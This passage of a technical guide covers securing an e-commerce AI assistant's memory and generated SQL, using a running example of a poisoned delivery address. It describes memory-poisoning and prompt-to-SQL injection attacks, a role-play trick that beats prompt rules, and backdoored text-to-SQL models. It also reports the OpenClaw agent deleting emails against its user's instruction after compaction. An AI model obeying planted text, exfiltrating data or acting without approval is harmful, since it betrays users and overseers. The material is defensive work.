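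| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Honest actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

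The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both did much better than the short description. The actions involved emails, documents and purchases, so the rates for memories may differ. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, but real customers would rarely see an attack, so they might be less alert.

For the planted entry, the shop should show Maria the exact change, its source and its effect: "Send all future parcels to the pick-up point instead of 12 Mill Lane? This request came from an email you forwarded." The software should write this message from the record, because a model that has read the email might repeat the attacker's wording. Her approval should apply only to that entry. If she closes the message without answering, the shop should quarantine the entry and keep sending her parcels to Mill Lane.

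## Keeping stored state current

Maria's Mill Lane address passes every check described so far, because she supplied it herself and nobody has altered it, but it will be wrong once she moves. The shop therefore has to record how long each entry stays valid and decide which facts the assistant should never retrieve from memory.

### When a fact was true and when the shop learned it

Suppose Maria moves on 1 September but doesn't tell the assistant until 9 September. The shop needs to store both the *valid time*, when the fact was true in the world, and the *transaction time*, when the system recorded it. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls this distinction critical for agent memory.

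Zep, a commercial memory service, records both. As Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zep*, its engine, Graphiti, stores each fact as a link between two things, such as Maria and an address, and gives the link four timestamps. Maria's addresses would look like this:

| Address | True from | True until | Recorded | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mill Lane | 1 March | 1 September | 3 March | 9 September |
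| 5 Quay Street | 1 September | (open) | 9 September | (open) |

When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts. If two of them contradict each other over the same period, Graphiti ends the old one at the moment the new one began:

$$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{old}) = t_{\text{valid}}(\text{new}).$$

On 9 September, Graphiti adds an end date of 1 September to Maria's Mill Lane row and keeps the row. If a parcel went to Mill Lane on 4 September, an auditor can see that Maria had already left but that the assistant had no record of her move yet. If the new address had overwritten the old one, sending the parcel there would look like the assistant's mistake.

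Intervals also handle changes that customers announce early. If Maria had mentioned the move on 20 August, Mill Lane would have stayed correct for another 12 days. The shop should therefore look up the address for the day the parcel is due to arrive, which is `$2` here:

```sql
SELECT address FROM customer_addresses
WHERE customer_id = $1
  AND valid_from <= $2
  AND (valid_until IS NULL OR valid_until > $2);
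```

Graphiti always gives priority to the information that arrived last, which can be a mistake. If Maria forwards an old invoice in October, the model could mistake it for current information and end the Quay Street entry. Ending an entry is a write, so the shop should apply its admission rules to it and not let outside text end an entry that Maria supplied.

### How well systems handle updated facts

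Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions, because both versions name the cyclist and match the question about equally well. Moving the newer of the two best matches to the top fixed the ranking, but made the answers from one model, Qwen2.5 14B, worse:

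| What the model received | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, ranked by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| The same, with the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Only the latest version of each fact | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The old version was still in the context, and the model often used it when there were no dates. A second model, GLM-4.6, did slightly better after the reordering, so the effect depends on the model.

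One outdated entry can make a model answer wrongly, even when the current fact is also in its context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, including the current fact, and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Replacing an unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The outdated facts often matched what the models had learned in training, which may have exaggerated the effect, and larger models may be less affected. Even so, the shop can easily leave superseded entries out of the context unless a customer asks about the past, and show dates on the rest.

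Recording the dates doesn't help if the search doesn't use them. In Murshed's test, Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83.3%. One release of Mem0, another memory product, had an updating step that a later release lacked. An auditor should therefore change a test customer's address, ask the assistant for it in a new session, and repeat the test after every upgrade.

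The systems also had to determine whether two statements were about the same fact. A method that matched people's full names ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time when later statements shortened those names. The shop can avoid this problem by storing each entry under a customer number and a fixed field, such as 4471 and `delivery_address`.

Some changes are harder to notice because nobody states them. If Maria once asked the shop to leave parcels with her neighbour at number 14, her move makes that entry useless, even if she never mentions the neighbour again. *STALE* tests such cases and simpler ones where the new information only implies that the old fact has changed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Zep, running on the older GPT-4o-mini, got 6.0%, less than the 8.7% GPT-4o-mini scored without it.

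LightMem, another memory system in the test, found the new information for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, yet 99% of its answers in those cases were wrong, so retrieval wasn't the main problem. The researchers' prototype, which decides which older memories still hold when new information arrives and also searches related subjects, raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 68.0%. The shop can more simply list which fields depend on which. When an address is no longer current, the code marks the neighbour, the safe place and the courier's notes as unknown, and the assistant asks about them before the next delivery.

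### When two sessions write at once

Maria has one chat open on her phone and another on her laptop, and both have loaded version 7 of her preferences. On the phone, she says she is now out on Mondays, and the software saves version 8. On the laptop, she asks for parcels to go in the porch. That session saves its own copy, which doesn't include the Monday change, so the change is lost. Database developers call this a lost update. As with two browser tabs adding to one transcript, the software can prevent this by allowing the save only if the record is still at version 7. Otherwise, it reloads the preferences and adds the porch instruction. Giving each preference its own row makes these collisions less common.

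An overnight job can cause the same damage more slowly. Suppose Maria gives her new address on Tuesday, and the job then extracts her old one, Mill Lane, from Monday's conversation. If the last write wins, the old address replaces the new one. The job should date each entry by the message it came from, not by when the job ran.

Sometimes two authorised sources disagree. For example, Maria types "5 Quay Street" in the chat, but a colleague enters "15 Quay Street" after a phone call. *MoM* (2026) tested this with two conflicting reports of where an object was, followed by a check that resolved the conflict. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, and 39.3% of its answers after the check were right. A system that recorded the conflict and waited to resolve it got 97.9% right.

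*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) settles conflicts with fixed rules instead of a model. The rules made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites than letting the last write win on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but they left more cases undecided. That trade-off suits the shop, which can mark both addresses as disputed and ask Maria before it sends anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that few works on graph memories address simultaneous updates or who may rewrite a fact.

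### Expire, replace or look up

If another system has the authoritative value for a kind of entry, the assistant should read it there every time. If no other system has it and the fact has a natural end, the shop should give the entry an expiry date. All other entries stay until something replaces them.

| Kind of entry | Rule | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, prices, store credit, stock, parcel status | Read afresh | Looks up the value immediately before using it |
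| Holiday dates, a temporary pick-up point | Set an expiry | Stops retrieving the entry after that date |
| Delivery address, usual delivery instructions | Replace on conflict | Ends the old entry and marks dependent ones as unknown |
| Steps in a procedure | Replace on conflict, with a review date | Asks a colleague to confirm the steps when the date arrives |

Permissions need particular care because the assistant can learn about them in conversation, and a copy in long-term memory could remain after the user withdraws them. When Maria allows her brother to ask about her orders, the code should save this permission in her account settings and check those settings on every request. If she withdraws the permission, it then ends immediately, even in a conversation her brother already has open.

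Looking up a value again doesn't remove the old one from the transcript. If the assistant quoted £35 for a lamp yesterday and the price is now £39, both figures are in the context. The software should add the new price with the time of the lookup, and the shop has to decide whether to honour the earlier quote.

An expiry date can also require too many questions for the few errors it corrects. If one customer in ten moves each year, about 5% of stored addresses would be wrong after six months, since $1 - 0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.05$. If addresses expired at that point, the shop would have to question 100 customers to correct about five addresses. Showing the address in every order confirmation would catch most of the same errors without an extra question.

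### The gap between checking and acting

Even a fresh value can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. Suppose Maria wants to buy a £28 kettle with her store credit, and an order from her laptop goes through during the chat:

| Time | Event | Credit | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assistant reads Maria's credit and offers to use it | £30 | 12 |
| 10:00:40 | The order from her laptop takes £25 | £5 | 13 |
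| 10:01:10 | Maria answers "yes" in the chat | £5 | 13 |
| 10:01:12 | The assistant takes £28 | −£23 | 14 |

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Reading the credit again at 10:01:11 would shorten the gap but not close it, because another order could still arrive before the payment. The database has to compare the version and change the credit in one step:

```sql
UPDATE store_credit
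SET balance = balance - $1, version = version + 1
WHERE customer_id = $2 AND version = $3;
```

The software fills in 28, 4471 and 12, the version the assistant based its offer on. The row is now at version 13, so the command updates no rows. The software detects this, reads the credit again and reports to Maria that she has £5 left. For this to work, every program that changes the credit, including the website, has to raise the version number.

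Such gaps are often longer in an assistant than in ordinary software. A model may take several seconds to answer, and the toaster refund waited until the next day for a colleague's approval. The approval should therefore include the version of the order that the colleague saw.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this flaw in language-model agents. It used 66 realistic tasks to test rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools. Combined, these measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. The shop can close the gap completely in its own database but often can't on a courier's website,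 so there the assistant should check as late as possible and confirm the result afterwards.

### Instructions lost in long conversations

Compaction can make stored state wrong by leaving something out. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her post, which Willison quotes, her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

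Yue gave this explanation herself. She adds in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

A later experiment makes her account plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar task and instruction. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Across their wider tests, summaries and other ways of shortening the context kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

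Summaries did better in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from its files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Losses also build up over repeated compactions. In a separate programming test with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth, although the summarising prompt included a request for constraints.

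After compaction, models are most likely to break the rules they wouldn't follow unprompted. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models that never broke a rule while they could see it. After compaction, they broke company rules, such as a spending limit, in 50% of cases, but general safety rules in only 6%. The shop's £50 refund limit is this kind of company rule.

A user can also cause this loss deliberately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Agents Under Attack*, a broader study of agents that analyse databases. They filled the context with the results of harmless requests, then sent a request that the policy prohibited. In DB-GPT, an open-source framework, the attack worked in 12% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with GPT-5.2, 28% with Gemini 3 Flash and 44% with DeepSeek V3.2. It worked in 24% of attempts on Google's BigQuery and none on Databricks.

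Each of these percentages comes from 25 attempts, so 12% means three successes. Even if the attack worked 11% of the time on Databricks, all 25 independent attempts would fail in about one of every 20 such tests. Databricks often cited its policy when it refused attacks of this general kind, so the researchers recommended keeping policy instructions in place throughout the session.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

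The remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations when a rule was in the system message, which compaction did not alter. It increased violations by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory. Putting the rules back in full after each compaction reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

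The shop's own rules can stay in the developers' instructions, but customers may set rules too, as Maria would if she wrote, "Don't start the return until I've spoken to my sister." Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any such rule into a list, which the software appended to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, and the main model complied in 93–96% of tests. Because the small model read only users' messages, an email or web page that the agent opened couldn't add a rule.

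The shop's list could contain Maria's exact words, the message number and the event that ends the rule. After each compaction, ordinary code can check that every active rule is in the new context and stop the run if one is missing. When Maria says she has spoken to her sister, the code closes the rule. Otherwise, the list would be out of date and the assistant would keep refusing to start the return.

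An agent may still break a rule that is visible to it. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the lost instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The shop should therefore also build its most important rules into its tools. The returns tool can block label creation while Maria's rule is open, and the refund tool can reject any refund above £50 unless the shop's records contain a colleague's approval.

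## Tracing and removing poisoned memories

Suppose Maria is in a hurry on 3 June and presses "yes" when the software asks about the pick-up point. The planted entry is now in long-term memory as her confirmed preference. Two weeks later, a stranger collects her parcel across town, and she complains. By then, the assistant has used the entry in several conversations and written new memories after each one.

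*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that no single session contains evidence of the whole attack. Planting the poisoned memory looks like an ordinary write, and its later use looks like an ordinary read. The shop can connect the two only if its records link the sessions.

### Spotting poison at retrieval

The software can check memories each time it retrieves them, before the assistant acts. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) retrieve several related memories, normally four, and have the model reason about the request with each one separately. Their software then drops any memory that leads to reasoning too different from the rest. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate store, and the assistant has to revise any plan that resembles a saved lesson.

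Every attack on an undefended hospital-records agent succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut success at the retrieval stage to about 2%, in line with the paper's headline reduction of over 95%. But with one retrieval method, 36.17% of attacks still achieved their final goal, and with another, 12.77% did. The agent's accuracy on legitimate hospital tasks fell in three of four setups, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

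This comparison works only if most of the retrieved memories are genuine. When Wei and colleagues retrieved eight memories instead of two, the attack's final success rate in one setup fell from 42.13% to 4.25%. But Sunil and colleagues had found that retrieving more records helped the attacker in their hospital test. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that the defence stopped none of the attacks on a hospital-records agent once most entries were forged.

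A single memory has nothing to be compared with, so the adapted version of A-MemGuard used in the benchmark *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. That would often happen in the shop, because Maria may have only one entry about where to send parcels. Copies are also a problem, since a planted entry and two summaries of it would get three votes. The shop can count entries with a common source as one vote.

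*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) uses metadata to catch coordinated attacks. A dozen notes about a new returns centre from two accounts in one afternoon would look suspicious whatever their wording. But the single sentence in Maria's email would leave no such pattern.

Another approach keeps a protected record outside the assistant's own memory and checks each action against it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, trained a small model to do both. At each step, the model updates a short record of what the user wants and any warning signs, then uses the record to approve or block the next tool call. In the shop, the record might note that the pick-up point came from a forwarded email.

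The researchers tested attacks that combined harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the assistant still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. A trained judge without the record let 16.7% of attacks through. Training was also necessary, because untrained models with the record blocked every legitimate task.

Attackers' success rate rose to 25% when they could read the record and the judge's reasons and had a strong AI agent rewrite their requests. In one such case, the attacker supplied an innocent explanation that nothing in the conversation contradicted. The shop's record should therefore take facts such as Maria's address from her account. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested attacks of at most 24 turns and left memory poisoning to future work, so their results provide little evidence about an entry planted weeks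 earlier.

### Freezing and copying the store

Once a check or a complaint points to a bad memory, the shop should stop it spreading before deleting anything. Each step depends on records that the shop must already have been keeping:

| Step | Records and controls needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Freeze writes | A switch for every route into memory, and a list of open sessions |
| Save a snapshot | Earlier versions of entries that the software has changed or merged |
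| Find the entry and its source | The memories in the context for each reply, the tool calls, and each entry's provenance record |
| Follow what came from it | Parent entries for every memory, and a log of what the assistant wrote to other systems |
| Remove or restore | Dated backups, and a log of every write and deletion since |
| Check later behaviour | The original request, and the correct result for it |

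The freeze has to cover overnight jobs and the summariser that runs when a session ends. If customers' memories are separate, freezing Maria's may be enough. The assistant can keep working without long-term memory, though it will ask customers for information they have already given. The software can hold new memories in quarantine. Open sessions may already have the bad entry in their context, so the software should close them or rebuild the context without it.

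The snapshot should include the entries, the search index and the parent links. It contains the poisoned entries, so the shop should label it as evidence and keep it apart from the backups to prevent anyone from restoring it by mistake.

### Finding the entry responsible

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, look for the memory that explains a harmful action. They remove one retrieved memory, run the same request again and see whether the harm disappears. The influence of a memory $m$ is

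$$I(m) = h(y) - h(y_{-m}),$$

where $y$ is what the assistant originally did, $y_{-m}$ is what it does without $m$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise.

With the planted entry in memory, Maria's parcel goes to the pick-up point, so $h(y) = 1$. Without it, the parcel goes to Mill Lane, so the entry's influence is $1 - 0 = 1$. Removing the entry about Fridays changes nothing, so its influence is 0. The shop should run these tests on a copy with the real delivery tools disconnected, or each test could redirect another parcel.

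Tan and colleagues add a score for entries that contradict similar memories, then delete the entries with the highest combined scores. They tested this against MINJA, the attack through ordinary customer questions, using GPT-4o:

| What the researchers did | Attacks that still worked: question answering | Attacks that still worked: shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Deleted the same number of entries at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
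| Used the replay score alone | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Used both scores | 0% | 0% |

The method failed once about a quarter of the memory was poisoned, with the attack still working in 60.0% of question-answering tests and 86.7% of shopping tests. If two copies of the planted entry can each send Maria's parcel to the pick-up point, removing only one changes nothing, so both score 0. The shop can instead remove whole groups of entries that share a source. When much of the memory is poisoned, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version.

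Replay also depends on someone noticing the harm and knowing what the assistant read. The log should include every memory placed in the context, even those the search didn't return directly. Yang and colleagues give an example from the memory system Memora, in which a harmless fact matched the request and brought in a linked, poisoned record of an earlier session. Without a log, the shop can run the search again, but the results may differ because the memory has changed since.

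The entry's provenance record then leads back to session M-322 and the forwarded email. The shop should search the memory tables directly for anything else that came from that email. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the graph-based system Graphiti had stored the poison word for word, but its normal search returned only extracted facts, which didn't include the poison.

### How one poisoned result spreads

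Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow one piece of poisoned content through later sessions. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of tasks that share one memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. Ninety-three trajectories stay within one area, 31 mix areas, and the other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and then does nothing more. The researchers measure five things:

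- **Insertion** is whether any recognisable part of the poison reaches memory, including a paraphrase or fragment.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later sessions in which the software puts poison back into the context.
- **Persistence** means that a later session retrieves an entry from the original write.
- **Propagation** means that a later session retrieves poison from an entry that the system created or rewrote after the original write.
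- **Later effect** is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

They ran the attacks on five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna. They also had another model improve the attack text for each system, using a description of the system and feedback from separate practice tasks. These are the results for trajectories that stay within one area:

| Memory system | Stored (improved attack) | Retrieved (improved attack) | Acted on (original attack) | Acted on (improved attack) |
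|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 100.00% | 30.61% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

Improving the attack raised the later effect by about 2 to 31 percentage points. A-MEM stored and retrieved the poison about as often as before, but once the poison was in the context, the agent obeyed it roughly twice as often.

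To see where the retrieved poison came from, the researchers compared snapshots of memory from before and after the attack session. For the improved attacks, the later sessions that retrieved poison divide as follows:

| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.16% | 13.29% | 49.55% |
| Graphiti | 62.67% | 17.51% | 19.82% |
| Letta | 46.48% | 0.59% | 52.93% |
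| Mem0 | 53.94% | 4.33% | 41.73% |
| Memora | 47.72% | 12.46% | 39.82% |

For A-MEM, the sessions that drew on later entries make up

$$13.29\% + 49.55\% = 62.84\%.$$

About 93 of every 100 later sessions retrieved poisoned entries, and about 59 of those 93 drew on at least one later entry. Deleting the original entries just before these sessions would have left the later ones available to retrieve. Deleting the originals straight after the attack would have worked much better, because few or no later entries would have existed yet.

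MemoryDojo doesn't copy retrieved memories back into the record of a session, so the later entries came from what the agent said and did, or from the memory system rewriting older notes. The shop's assistant could spread its planted entry in the same way, for example by sending a parcel to the pick-up point and then storing the delivery as a success.

The attacks were weaker when the memory already held legitimate conversations. In the mixed trajectories, with about 48 earlier conversations added, A-MEM retrieved the poison in 37.98% of later sessions, down from 69.99%, and the rate of later effects fell from 8.24% to 4.66%. For Letta, that rate fell from 14.29% to zero. But the systems stored the poison about as often as before, and with Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45.16% of runs. A shop with years of customer history may therefore see fewer effects while the poison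 stays in its assistant's memory.

### Choosing what to remove

Maria's memory now contains these entries:

| Entry | Date | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 3 June | Out on Fridays | Maria's message |
| 88 | 3 June | Send all parcels to the pick-up point | Forwarded email |
| 94 | 10 June | Out on Fridays; uses the pick-up point | 87 and 88 |
| 101 | 17 June | Delivery to the pick-up point succeeded | 94 and the task record |
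| 103 | 20 June | Ring the bell twice | Maria's message |

If the software stores each parent link as a row, a single query can follow the links from the email through any number of generations:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(id) AS (
  SELECT entry_id FROM memory_parents WHERE parent_id = $1
  UNION
  SELECT p.entry_id
  FROM memory_parents p
  JOIN affected a ON p.parent_id = a.id
)
SELECT id FROM affected;
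```

With the email's identifier as `$1`, the query returns entries 88, 94 and 101. Starting from the email also finds any other memory that came from it, which starting from entry 88 might miss. The shop then has three possible repairs:

| Repair | Poison that may remain | Honest data lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete entry 88 | Entries 94 and 101 | None |
| Remove everything derived from the email | Anything with a missing parent link | Any honest facts stored only in 94 or 101 |
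| Restore the backup from 2 June | None, if the attack began after the backup | Entries 87 and 103, and other customers' changes if the backup covers the whole store |

Removing everything derived from the email works in this case because Maria's Friday preference is still stored in entry 87. If the software had deleted that entry when it created the merged one, the shop would have to recover entry 87 first.

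Parent links can also mark too much, because they include everything the model could read. In the A-MEM test, 93% of later sessions had poison in their context, so these links would mark nearly everything written afterwards. The shop should quarantine the marked entries, then extract Maria's preferences again from her own messages. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution in Zep Agent Skills. If someone deletes a record that supports a stored skill, the software withdraws the skill from search until someone repairs it.

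Missing links are harder to deal with, and the laundering that Louck tested can cause them. For example, the assistant might write the pick-up point into an order's delivery notes and later read it back as the shop's own data. The shop therefore has to follow the log of tool calls into `orders` and any other system the assistant can change. Removing memories won't correct those records or recover the parcel.

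Rolling back is the better choice when many parent links are missing or the poison has spread widely. But the poison may have been inactive for weeks, so the shop has to find out when it arrived before choosing a backup. Restoring an old backup can also bring back expired entries and data that customers asked the shop to delete. After the restore, the shop should repeat those deletions and then reapply the later writes that it can trace to honest sources.

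### Checking the repair

The planted entry could come back if the assistant reads the same email again or an overnight job processes the old conversation. The shop should block that email as a source of memories and exclude the affected messages from the job before turning memory writes back on.

It can then repeat the delivery request that went wrong and try related requests in new sessions. The parcel should go to Mill Lane, and the assistant should still know that Maria is out on Fridays. Testing both will show whether the repair removed too little or too much.

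A few normal replies don't prove that the poison is gone. In MemoryDojo's tests with a long honest history, A-MEM's agent acted on the poison in only about 12% of the sessions that retrieved it, so ten test conversations could all look normal. The shop should also check which memories the software retrieved in each test, and set an alert in case the pick-up point's address reappears in a later session.

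## Checking a generated query before it runs

Even with a clean memory, the assistant can do harm through the database. It writes its own SQL to answer questions about `orders`, and one bad query could reveal or delete every customer's purchase records. The shop therefore needs ordinary code between the model and the database to control which queries run.

### From question to answer

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in everyday language into a database query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The model has to translate "how many" into SQL's `COUNT(*)` and "in 2023" into a condition on the year.

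Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, describe how frameworks such as LangChain handle a question:

1. The software puts the question into a prompt template, together with instructions and a description of the tables. The model replies with a query.
2. The software extracts the query and runs it on the database.
3. The software adds the resulting rows to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

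In LangChain's simpler setup, the "chain", these steps run once per question. An agent can repeat them and write a new query after reading the results of the last one. The SQL agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also writes Python code to analyse the results, and continues until it decides it has enough to answer. The check belongs between writing a query and running it, and it has to cover every query the agent writes.

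### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt-to-SQL injection, the user asks the assistant for something harmful. For example, Jonas could ask for a list of everyone's orders. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested such requests on a job site they had built. Its chatbot used GPT-3.5 and had full rights to the database. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed records and listed all users' details. Each attack succeeded in all 20 attempts.

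The researchers then added rules to the prompt. A rule against changing data withstood a simple request to ignore it, but failed when the attacker told the model to play an assistant that could run any command. Another rule, limiting results to the logged-in user, failed when the attacker claimed to be someone else. In the shop, Jonas would only have to write that he is customer 4471.

In indirect injection, the harmful text is already in the database. Suppose the shop stores customers' reasons for returning goods, and someone types an instruction to the assistant into that field. A week later, a colleague asks for the latest complaints. The model writes a harmless query, but the rows it returns include the instruction, and the model may follow it when it reads them. In their study of data agents, Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can also hide text in comments on the schema, the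 description of the tables.

If the assistant can run only one query per question, the planted text can distort its answer but can't lead to a second query. An agent can run more queries after reading the text. On the job site, planted text made the agent replace another user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account by resetting the password. The agent then ran another query to answer the original question, so the user saw nothing unusual.

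Bound parameters don't prevent either attack, because the model writes the whole statement. If Jonas asks for everyone's orders, the database receives a well-formed query, so a tool that looks for SQL injection won't flag it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the underlying flaw. In the shop, that component is the code that runs the query.

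### Attacks on five applications

Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. They tested four of the applications with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dataherald only with GPT-4:

| Application | User asks for a forbidden change | Stored text alters an answer | Stored text triggers a hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
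| Dataherald | Not possible | Worked | Not possible |
| streamlit_agent, SQL version | Worked | Worked | Worked with GPT-4 only |
| streamlit_agent, MRKL version | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| qabot | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Na2SQL | Worked | Worked | Not possible |

Dataherald's code refuses every query that writes to the database, so neither kind of forbidden change was possible. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, so planted text can't trigger a second. Some applications also limited the length of query results, which made the hidden change harder but didn't rule it out. None of these designs stopped stored text from altering an answer.

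The analysts generally found GPT-4 harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5, though some indirect attacks were harder to carry out against GPT-3.5. Both versions date from 2023, so the results for them are now mainly of historical interest. The two designs still matter because they don't depend on the model.

### Tests with newer models

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect injection on five models from 2025. A LangChain SQL agent answered questions about employees from a public table and a private one, which contained social security numbers. The attacker planted an instruction in the public table without knowing the database's structure. When someone with access to both tables asked an ordinary question, the agent received the instruction to copy those numbers into the public table.

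The researchers tried ten such instructions on databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. This is how many ordinary questions it took, on average, for one attack to succeed:

| Model | 5 rows | 20 rows | 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 30 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 | 250 | 167 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 250 | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success | No success |

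Even the low success rates matter in a busy system. Naik and colleagues calculate that one successful attack in 500 questions could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended on the setup, as some attacks succeeded when a second agent passed users' questions to the SQL agent. Newer models may resist better, but an organization that relies on this would have to repeat the test after every change of model or setup.

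A model can also write a harmful query when neither the user's input nor the database contains an attack. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) explains how someone who corrupts the training data can link a complete sentence to a malicious command. The model then answers ordinary questions well but produces the planted SQL when a user enters that sentence. Lin and colleagues (2025) also studied such backdoors.

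Normal accuracy tests would miss a backdoor like this, and a filter on users' questions would probably let the sentence through because it can look innocent. The shop usually can't inspect its model's training data either. Checking the query still works, because the check doesn't depend on why the model wrote it.

### Instructions and keyword filters

The shop can choose between four kinds of check. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows how each would treat three queries:

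| Check | Honest search for a "drop-leaf table" | Query for other customers' email addresses | Several statements in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Runs | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Keyword filter | Blocks it if "drop" is on the list | Runs | May run |
| Parser with a list of what is allowed | Runs | Blocks it | Blocks them if it reads the text as the database does |
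| Fixed queries | Runs if the developers wrote a product search | Not available | Not available |

Instructions take almost no effort to add and help an honest model write suitable queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) tested how well models follow them, using 21,502 questions paired with a user's role and access rules. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. Many systems that did well without restrictions frequently broke the rules, especially those with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Some models applied the rules correctly in their reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. Extra training and worked examples helped only a little.

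A keyword filter is more predictable but doesn't understand the query. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, one database connector's read-only mode only checked that the text started with SELECT, so an attacker could add other statements after it. A list of forbidden words only works if the developers think of everything dangerous. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that its PostgreSQL connector had an incomplete list, which might let attackers change data during read-only use. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a second flaw that might let them run operating-system commands if the connector used a highly privileged database account on a self-managed server.

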